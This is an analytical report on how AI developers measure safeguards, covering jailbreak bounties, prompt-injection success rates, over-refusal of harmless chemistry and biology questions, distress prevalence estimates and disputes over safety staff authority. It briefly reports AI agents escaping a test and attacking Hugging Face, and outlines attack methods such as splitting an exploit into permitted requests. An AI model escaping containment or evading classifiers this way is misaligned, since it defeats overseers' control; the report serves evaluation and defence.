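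The large fall in compute is hard to dispute. Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure came from that small sample in 2025. The two-classifier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but a result that good would occur by luck about 12% of the time. The four campaigns also differed, because Anthropic replaced half of the questions and raised the top prize to $35,000 partway through the series.

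Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools. A finding of no universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who was looking. Anthropic has also had the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, attack versions of the system, but the published result for the final system comes from the bounty.

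### A content policy with an attack study

The constitution is in effect a content policy. It lists what breaks the rule and what doesn't, as OpenAI's guide to writing rules for its moderation model recommends. Including the second list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40% in Sharma and colleagues' tests. When a version refused too many harmless questions on some subject, the researchers added that subject to the permitted list and trained again, much as a platform's policy team revises a rule after a series of mistaken removals.

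They also found that a model with no safety training made the best starting point for a classifier. A safety-trained model had probably learned a broader definition of harm than the classifier needed, so it might flag any talk of explosives when the rule covered only chemical weapons. Platforms have the same problem with reviewers who remove whatever they find offensive instead of what the policy forbids.

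Anthropic's evaluation method comes from adversarial machine learning. Anthropic scored its system by what informed, paid attackers could get out of it, and published the results of the best attacks. OpenAI's moderation team had scored its 2022 classifier on text samples that the team labelled by hand.

The methods of content moderation and adversarial machine learning fit together here, though former platform staff didn't necessarily bring the moderation methods. The paper's list of contributions credits researchers and engineers with the data, classifiers and tests, and three colleagues with expertise on the harms, but it doesn't mention a policy team. Anyone who has to specify which chemistry questions a model should refuse will probably end up writing something like a moderation manual.

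### Attackers nobody had met

Adversarial machine learning researchers had complained for years that their field's threat models were unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the research on adversarial images, co-wrote the paper.

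Gilmer and colleagues wanted every threat model to specify whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or just any wrong answer, how much the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker may change. They also wanted it to specify who moves first and whether the losing side can try again. Most of the papers they reviewed assumed that the attacker had to start from a given image and alter it so slightly that no person would notice. Gilmer and colleagues could think of few real attackers who faced those constraints.

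For more plausible examples, adversarial researchers turned to problems that trust-and-safety teams already had. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a filter that recognises copyrighted video, but his viewers don't mind if the picture looks odd. Someone who posts intimate photographs of a former partner needs the person to remain recognisable and cares little about the rest of the image. Neither attacker has any reason to make the changes invisible.

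Security was never the only reason for research on adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues valued them as a measure of progress because they reveal a gap between machines and people that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. A network that beats people at recognising pictures may do worse than the least informed person once somebody alters the pictures. This justifies the experiments but doesn't make them evidence about whether a product is secure.

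Sharma and colleagues answer these questions much better in their threat model, which describes a plausible person, what he wants, and why he needs many answers. Its weakest part is the order in which attacker and defender act. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then learn from the attack. In a bounty, the defence stays fixed while people attack it, whereas a company running a live service can keep watching and responding, as trust-and-safety teams have always done. A bounty therefore leaves out the part of the defence that trust-and-safety staff know best.

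### Harm without a definition

Rando and colleagues think the move to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. In their paper, titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* in its 2026 version, they warn that another decade of work may achieve little.

Jailbreaks have no formal test of success and no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in image attacks, since a user can type anything. Optimisation finds good attacks on image classifiers automatically, but people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. This partly explains why Anthropic needed hundreds of testers and kept going back to them. Each round of testing ends when the money or the volunteers run out, without establishing how bad the worst attack would be.

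Researchers usually ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this method. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless. Judges may also be vulnerable to attack. If the defence is a filter similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, making the defence look nearly perfect. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, because most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

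These faults apply to Anthropic's studies to some degree. Its classifiers and its grader were both versions of Claude, so they could share blind spots. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed the outcome for only 0.26%. Employees also reviewed the bounty reports. Comparing answers with an unguarded model's is a sensible way to define harm for ten chosen questions, and it avoids having to define harm for all questions, which would be hopeless.

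The habit of publishing failures has survived only partly in industry. Anthropic publishes how many attacks succeeded and what types they were, but outsiders can't repeat these tests. The company left out some details of the classifiers to protect them, and developers often change their products without announcing it.

Rando and his co-author Carlini took jobs at Anthropic, so they evidently think the work is worth doing despite their doubts about how to tell when it succeeds.

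### Short lists of harms

Adversarial researchers prefer targets that everyone can agree on, such as weapons. The treaty that the chemical weapons constitution relies on has official lists of chemicals, but no such list defines when a model is flattering a delusional user or becoming a lonely user's only friend.

The chemical weapons classifier has a narrow target. Its constitution's list of content to let through includes planning a school shooting, stealing someone's identity, and running a sextortion scam, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images. The researchers listed these harms to train the classifier to ignore them. Claude's own training and Anthropic's other classifiers are supposed to deal with them.

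This is a reasonable division of labour, and the narrowness partly explains why the system refuses so few harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues also argue that the method is flexible, since a developer can write a new constitution and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand. But they demonstrated this by moving from several kinds of weapons to chemical weapons. That flexibility remains to be shown for less clearly defined harms, and the method would not help much where there is no attacker, as with emotional reliance on a chatbot.

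A developer risks mistaking the strength of this one safeguard for the safety of the product. A model may withstand 1,736 hours of experts trying to make it answer questions about nerve agents and still give a frightened person bad advice about a drug overdose.

### Ordinary users

A bounty gives the developer no information about how a safeguard affects most users, who aren't attacking it. The participants are all trying to get forbidden answers, and nobody wins a prize for finding a harmless question that the system refuses.

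Sharma and colleagues did measure the effect on other users, and it was much larger for those asking about chemistry. Refusals across all users rose by less than half a percentage point. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, however, Claude refused 3.6% without classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling refusals. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, which a research chemist might plausibly ask, compared with 1.5% of simpler ones. A chemist who relies on Claude at work would notice the increase in refusals.

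The researchers expect this to improve and have some evidence, since larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on technical questions at the same level of robustness. The 2026 system has a lower refusal rate overall, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe, when tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. They don't report how often the final system refuses chemists or biologists. Platform staff would probably have asked for that figure, because they are used to complaints from groups whose posts disappear more often than other people's.

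There is also a trade-off between preventing misuse and helping legitimate users, because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Anthropic's hiring notice for the Safeguards team, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, calls the boundary between useful and risky science "thin and complicated", and describes cyberattacks as especially hard to tell from legitimate security work. Attacking the system cannot determine how many students the developer should turn away to stop one poisoner, because that depends on how much the developer values helping the students and preventing the poisoning.

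### From a weakness to less harm

A bounty shows that an attack works, but not that somebody could do damage with it. Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate that risk with a simple probability model, in which making a weapon takes *N* steps that must all succeed. A novice succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full help from an unguarded AI model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. From their best tester's results, the researchers assumed that an attacker would get full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

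A 95% success rate per step compounds to about 8% over 50 steps, while a 77% rate compounds to about 0.0002%. In the researchers' simulation, the classifiers typically cut the chance of success by a factor of about 100,000.

The researchers call the model an illustration. It gives the novice one try at each step, though they admit that a real person who got a bad answer could ask again, look it up or repeat the experiment. If the novice could retry until each step worked, most of the advantage would disappear and he would only be slower. The model does explain why the team cared so much about universal jailbreaks.

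The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by that choice when the 2025 results came out. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on the attacker, because a novice needs nearly every answer, while a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one. Anthropic's classifiers also stop some requests like the chemist's, but the company did not design its headline results to measure how many.

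Some successful attacks also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% and 49% under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. The researchers were only partly reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggested that someone could find an attack that did less damage to the model's abilities.

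Stopping an attack on one company's model may send the attacker to another's. A commenter on Anthropic's hiring notice argued that most misuse through developers' own services would involve models from other companies, and that anyone could download open models that were 6 to 12 months behind the best. The new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, who wrote the notice and had just left Google DeepMind, replied that good safeguards put pressure on competitors, and that Anthropic's work had influenced him at DeepMind. This is one person's account, though he was in a position to know. His reply doesn't address open models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

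In slides that favored monitoring and auditing over certification, Mądry argued that demanding a full list of what a model should withstand, down to changes in weather, lighting or paint, conflicts with the reason people need machine learning. Presumably he meant that they use it for tasks whose rules they can't write down. He wanted tools that help people notice a model's consistent mistakes and correct them precisely.

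Anthropic now does some of this, and the hiring notice describes combining the question, the answer and signals from the user's account. These methods resemble those Vinay Rao and his colleagues had used on platforms. They work best on harms that a company can tolerate a few times, such as spam or a fraud campaign. Monitoring finds a problem after it has begun, but Anthropic built its classifiers for a danger in which even one complete set of answers might cause unacceptable harm.

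## Why can the two groups' measures disagree about the same safeguard?

Trust-and-safety staff usually judge a safeguard by its average effect on real traffic, using prevalence, precision, recall and the share of decisions that staff reverse on appeal. Adversarial researchers judge it by the worst a determined person can do to it, using the attack success rate, the effort an attack takes and whether any jailbreak is universal. So a classifier can do well on one set of measures and badly on the other even if both groups measure correctly.

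### One classifier, measured both ways

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful, a prevalence of 0.001%. A classifier flags 95 of the 100, so its recall is 95%. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000 conversations. Its precision is 95 out of roughly 50,100, or about 0.2%. If reviewing each flagged conversation takes five minutes, the company needs more than 500 reviewers working eight-hour days to find those 95.

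Precision is this low because the harm is so rare. If 100,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same classifier's precision would be about 66%.

Appeals add limited information. If 1,000 of the 50,000 wrongly flagged users appeal and staff reverse 900 of the decisions, the company learns that most of the contested decisions were wrong, but it learns nothing about the 49,000 users who didn't notice or didn't bother to appeal.

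Suppose an attacker wants one harmful answer and has a 5% chance of getting it at each attempt, the same as the classifier's miss rate. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt and reaches 92% at the fiftieth. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful conversations would therefore stop an attacker who makes fifty attempts only 8% of the time.

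If the developer bans the account after the fifth blocked attempt, the attacker's chance of success falls from 92% over fifty attempts to 23%. Without a ban, the developer would have to cut the chance per attempt from 5% to about 0.5% to get the same result over fifty attempts. But an attacker who opens ten accounts in turn has fifty attempts again, and the chance returns to 92%, so the value of the ban depends almost entirely on how hard it is to open another account.

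A ban rule also has to allow for false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.5% per conversation, a harmless user who has three conversations a day will get five or six wrong flags a year. Unless the developer counts flags only over a short period or has someone read them, it will ban harmless people who use the product most.

Some changes improve one group's measures and worsen the other's. Suppose the developer adds a second classifier that rechecks everything the first one flags, confirms 95% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false ones. About 590 conversations then stay flagged each day, of which 90 are harmful. A trust-and-safety manager would probably welcome this change, because precision rises from 0.2% to 15% and six or seven reviewers could read every flagged conversation. A researcher worried about nerve agents would not, because the attacker now gets through if either classifier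 misses. The attacker's chance per attempt almost doubles, to 9.75%, and the chance of success before the ban rises from 23% to 40%.

### When attempts aren't independent

These calculations treat each attempt as a separate roll of a twenty-sided die. Real attempts depend on one another, and the most serious case is a reusable jailbreak. Finding one takes time, as it did for the testers of Anthropic's classifiers, but after that nearly every attempt succeeds. Whoever finds it can use it from a new account or post it online for people who could never have found it themselves. Their accounts may have no blocked attempts, in which case a rule that bans accounts after five blocked attempts would not stop them.

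The developer might not notice for some time. If 20 of the 100 harmful users in the example get hold of such a jailbreak, recall drops from 95% to 76%, but the number of flags barely changes. To measure recall directly, reviewers would have to look for missed cases among the unflagged conversations. With five missed cases in almost 10 million conversations, they would read about two million on average for each one they found. Developers therefore estimate recall on test sets, which contain only the attacks they already know about.

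The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the new model, gives priority to broadly reusable attacks. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. This goal differs from a low success rate per attempt and needs a different test.

Attempts can also depart from independence in a way that helps the defender. The best public figures are on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company Zico Kolter co-founded. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer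 through a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted Anthropic's figures for two later models. The last column below shows the success rate that independent attempts would produce.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
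| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate is close to the 5% in the invented example, but its success rate after a hundred attempts was 63%, not 99%. This is probably because the scores average over many scenarios, and attacks succeed quickly in some and never in others. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after fifty.

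These figures may understate how often a real attacker succeeds, because a real attacker can learn from each failure. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, is a language model that can make 400 calls to the system under test. It finds out which calls the safeguards blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, so its fourth attempt is more likely to succeed than its first.

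The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. The attack that broke Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack's rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Account bans, which helped so much in the example, do little against prompt injection because the account belongs to the victim.

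### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Developers publish much less about averages over real traffic than about attacks. The best-known exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group.

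These tiny percentages represent large numbers of people. Gizmodo used the company's user count to calculate that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week, and that about nine million messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. The same user count gives roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI had doubts about these estimates and said they might change materially. Its footnote on precision and recall makes the same point as the invented example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

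A detector's errors can greatly change a prevalence estimate. Suppose the true share of users in distress is *P*, the detector's recall is *R* and its false positive rate is *f*. The share it flags is *R·P* + *f*·(1 − *P*), so *P* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*R* − *f*). If a detector flags 0.15% of users, has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 0.1% of users who aren't in distress, the true share is about 0.06%. If it has a recall of only 50% but never flags anyone wrongly, the true share is 0.30%. With Gizmodo's user count, those shares are about half a million and 2.4 million people. OpenAI published neither the recall nor the false positive rate of its detector and didn't say whether it had corrected for them.

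Feedbagel's *OpenAI data shows millions of ChatGPT users exhibit signs of psychological distress* summarises an article that objected that OpenAI's figures came with no outside audit or disclosed methodology. The criticism about the audit is fair, but the one about methodology is too strong, since OpenAI described its categories and how more than 170 clinicians contributed.

OpenAI also measured whether a new version of GPT-5 answered such users better. It did this in three ways, and the results differ considerably.

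| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall on a difficult test set, automated grading | Fall according to clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The middle column comes from OpenAI's scores before and after the update. On psychosis, for example, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of bad ones fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap. They also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Automated graders apply one written standard consistently, so they may make an improvement look more clear-cut than psychiatrists' ratings would.

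### Refusal and attack figures in 2026 system cards

In developers' 2026 system cards, two scores for the same model on the same subject can seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, but it refused only 10.3% of a set of severe biology jailbreaks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.8% and 98.2% respectively.

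The second test favored Astra because attacker models had produced the jailbreaks by trying to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected the earlier models to do badly and warned that the scores don't represent real traffic. It tried to make the comparison fairer by generating half of the prompts with an attacker model that it hadn't used in Astra's training. Both tests also left out the classifiers that guard the product, so 10.3% isn't the chance of getting dangerous advice from ChatGPT.

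OpenAI also tests against attackers who adjust to the model's answers over several turns. It counts the model as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts. This success rate corresponds to the 0.95ⁿ in the example.

The name of OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" can mislead. OpenAI builds them from deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent average traffic, and a reader who took them for averages would think ChatGPT is far more dangerous than it is.

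Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar gap between single messages and whole conversations. Without Anthropic's standing instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% (±14 points) of simulated conversations on the subject. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its website, the scores were 100% and 94%.

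A conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that explains little of the gap. If every reply were as safe as the model's single replies, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The simulated user also pushes the model gradually towards harm. Anthropic's policy experts describe this user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the part. The test is an attack based on the experts' knowledge of how real people behave.

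Anthropic's over-refusal figures are the closest thing in the card to a false positive rate. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive test requests without the instructions, and 0.34% with them. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, but they are not a sample of what customers ask, so 0.34% isn't the share of ordinary users whose requests the model refuses.

Some of these scores depend on how strictly answers are graded. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessors on single harmful requests, mainly because of its answers about illegal drugs. In one case it refused to give a dose for an injection but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict and counts many such answers as failures, though a drug charity might publish the same advice.

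A safeguard that blocks more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI says that Astra is safer and less likely to refuse legitimate requests than earlier models, but in biology its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra with the model's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI reports all of these results, but a biologist who read only the overview would expect fewer refusals.

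Attack success rates from different companies are hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 27.0% of cases. Schneier quotes Anthropic's figure for the same model as 20.0%. The two companies probably used different sets of attacks or different settings. So Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's card and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

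The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, Opus 5 could still be vulnerable in up to about 2% of attack scenarios. The sample isn't random, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

Effort is even harder to report, because there is no sensible way to convert processor hours into hours of skilled people's work. OpenAI says that one measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics processor. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then took measures against them. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 without finding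 a universal jailbreak.

The Trajectory Labs test also found a way of attacking that both kinds of measure miss. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a known flaw and testing the fix. In four of these sessions they got a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), though only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A classifier that applied Anthropic's policy perfectly would have flagged nothing in these conversations and still had 100% recall, and there was no jailbreak to count. Anthropic says it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided, but the report doesn't describe a test of this.

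Anthropic has tried to improve on a bare success rate by grading each jailbreak's severity on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate can differ greatly in severity, for instance if one circulates on social media and the other took a specialist a month of work.

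### Frequent harms and catastrophic ones

Averages over real traffic work well for measuring frequent, moderate harms, such as spam, insults and bad advice about minor ailments. Each case does limited damage that the company can often repair, so the total matters most. Prevalence and recall show whether the total is falling, and precision and appeals show how much the safeguard burdens other users. For these harms, a developer gains little by learning that an expert can get past the safeguard in twenty minutes.

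For rare and catastrophic harms, the averages contain almost no information. The chatbot in the example handles 3.65 billion conversations a year, and perhaps none of them comes from somebody with a serious plan to make a nerve agent, in which case recall can't be calculated. A year without an incident shows mainly that such people are rare, and the safeguard might still fail against the first one. The developer needs to know how long a capable attacker takes to get through, whether the method then works for every question, and whether other people could use it. It still needs averages, but only to count the chemists and biologists whom the safeguard turns away.

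Suicide risk doesn't fit neatly into either group's work. The harm is irreversible, but millions of messages a week show signs of it, and most of the people writing them aren't attacking the model. If the model answered 1% of the nine million messages in Gizmodo's calculation badly, up to 90,000 people a week might get a harmful reply, depending on how many wrote more than once. Jailbreak tests would miss these failures, but developers would find them by regularly sampling real conversations and simulating ones long enough for the model's replies to get worse.

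Fraud and ordinary cybercrime call for both kinds of measure. The expected damage is roughly the number of attackers times the chance that each eventually succeeds times the damage per success. Developers can estimate the number of attackers from threat intelligence, and the chance of success from attack tests if the testers face the same bans and can open new accounts as easily as real criminals. For a biological weapon, nobody can reliably estimate the number of attackers or the damage, so the developer can only try to make the chance of success as small as possible.

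## How much authority have they had when safety and product goals conflicted?

When a product team wants to launch a product that a safeguards team thinks is too dangerous, safeguards staff may be able to block the release, may only advise the executives who decide, or may only act against abusive customers after launch. Most jobs that trust-and-safety staff took at AI developers combine advice before a release with enforcement after it.

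At OpenAI, senior executives and the board have the power to block a release. Under the Preparedness Framework published in December 2023, Aleksander Mądry's Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, and an internal group reviewed the results and made recommendations. OpenAI's leaders made the decisions, which the board could reverse. In September 2024 the company said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Among people who came from either profession, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, therefore has the clearest formal power over releases. But he is a director with a university post, not an employee, and there seems to be no public account of the committee delaying a release.

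Enforcement staff have limited authority to act on their own. After OpenAI's reviewers examined the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in 2025, the company banned it, but employees who wanted to alert the police had to persuade the company's leaders and failed.

Written rules don't show how often leaders follow the advice they get. Disputes over particular products are better evidence. The reasons people and companies give when somebody leaves are also better evidence, but they need more caution.

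### The dispute over adult mode

The best-documented conflict concerns "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting that would let adults have sexual conversations with the chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on X in October 2025 without warning his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being only hours earlier. Altman said he wanted to treat adults like adults, and also suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue.

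Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, led the team that writes the rules for customers and helps design their enforcement. She joined in mid-2024 with a group of former Meta staff who saw themselves as trying to change technology companies from the inside, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. She told colleagues that adult mode would harm users. She also thought OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company couldn't keep adult content away from teenagers.

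OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Beiermeister had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Neither side has published evidence that settles why she was dismissed. The dismissal came shortly before the planned launch, so a link to her objections looks plausible. But several other employees had also objected to adult mode, and the Journal reported no action against them. Whatever the reason, the dispute shows that her authority was limited. Her team wrote the rules, but Altman had publicly promised to change one of the most important ones, and she could only argue against the change.

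The outside advisers had no more success at first. When the council met in January, OpenAI told its members that it was going ahead with X-rated conversations. All of them opposed this, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, another copy of a Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. At one point, OpenAI's age-detection system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in millions.

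OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March, saying that other products came first, and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. There was also a technical obstacle, according to the article, because OpenAI had trained its earlier models to avoid such conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that employees doubted the project suited OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the likely gain too small for the risk. Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, put more weight on OpenAI's move towards tools for companies, which OpenAI had also given as its reason for closing its video app, Sora,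 less than a week before.

The objectors got what they wanted, at least for now, but OpenAI had overruled them in January, when the same arguments were available. By late March, investors had also objected, the age check was still a problem, and the company had decided to concentrate on other products. Staff objections probably helped by giving executives and investors reasons to stop, but they are unlikely to have been enough on their own.

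### Team leaders who left or changed jobs

When Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety in July 2023, there was little sign of a conflict between safety and product goals. He stayed on as a policy adviser, so he gave up enforcement but kept some influence on the rules. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*, he compared the "high-intensity phase" at OpenAI with the one his young children were going through, and said he had to put one of them first. The US Federal Trade Commission was then investigating whether OpenAI's products harmed consumers, but he didn't mention it. Nothing public suggests that the investigation influenced him, or that he ever had the power to block a release.

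Mądry's case is harder to interpret. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him from Preparedness, its catastrophic-risk team, to a job on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core AI safety, according to *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety. Reasoning was one of the company's main research subjects, so the move wasn't obviously a demotion for Mądry as a scientist, but it showed that OpenAI's leaders were willing to replace the head of Preparedness within a year of creating the team.

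Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes the message he posted at the time, in which he praised the company's technology and said he wanted to build what should come next as AI transformed the economy. He did not complain about safety. On 19 October he announced he was coming back because AI progress had entered "a different regime" and safety had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he had asked Mądry to return and work with him on the pace of progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy.

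Mądry's return makes it less likely that he left in protest. It also gives him direct access to one of the company's most senior people, although neither man named a formal position, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, he is an adviser again, perhaps with more influence than he had as the head of a team.

Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should answer users in emotional distress, moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Her work shaped what the model said, but there is no public sign that she could stop a launch. Her move doesn't show whether she expected Anthropic to listen to her more or had another reason, such as wanting different colleagues.

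Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic that February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes him complaining of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name any decision he had opposed, and his worries extended well beyond AI.

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's research, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. This was accurate, since Sharma led only the research team, but it also helped Anthropic by making his letter look less like a verdict on the company's products. Sharma did have some influence over releases, because Anthropic's own policy required classifiers like the ones he had worked on before it could release more capable models. A researcher in that position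 can in principle delay a release by reporting that the safeguard doesn't work. He doesn't say in his letter whether he ever had to.

### Virtue AI's four months at Meta

Meta parted with the founders and staff of Virtue AI after about four months, blaming clashing work styles. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to Asianet Newsable.

The founders' side is missing from the coverage. Meta never disclosed the terms on which it hired them, as People Matters noted, and no report mentions them having any authority over releases. "Work styles" could equally refer to a dispute over a launch or over meetings. Earlier in 2026 Meta had hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up for building AI agents, in the same way, so it didn't use this method only for safety staff. People hired as a group also have their own habits and their own boss, so they may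 find it harder to fit in than a single recruit would.

### Did OpenAI break up Preparedness?

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to head Preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to make changes across the company with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The job lasted about five months in that form.

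In July, when Saachi Jain took over from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of the month and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. This came weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

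An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, a technology news site that had repeated the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) now opens with this denial and an admission that its staff should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain.

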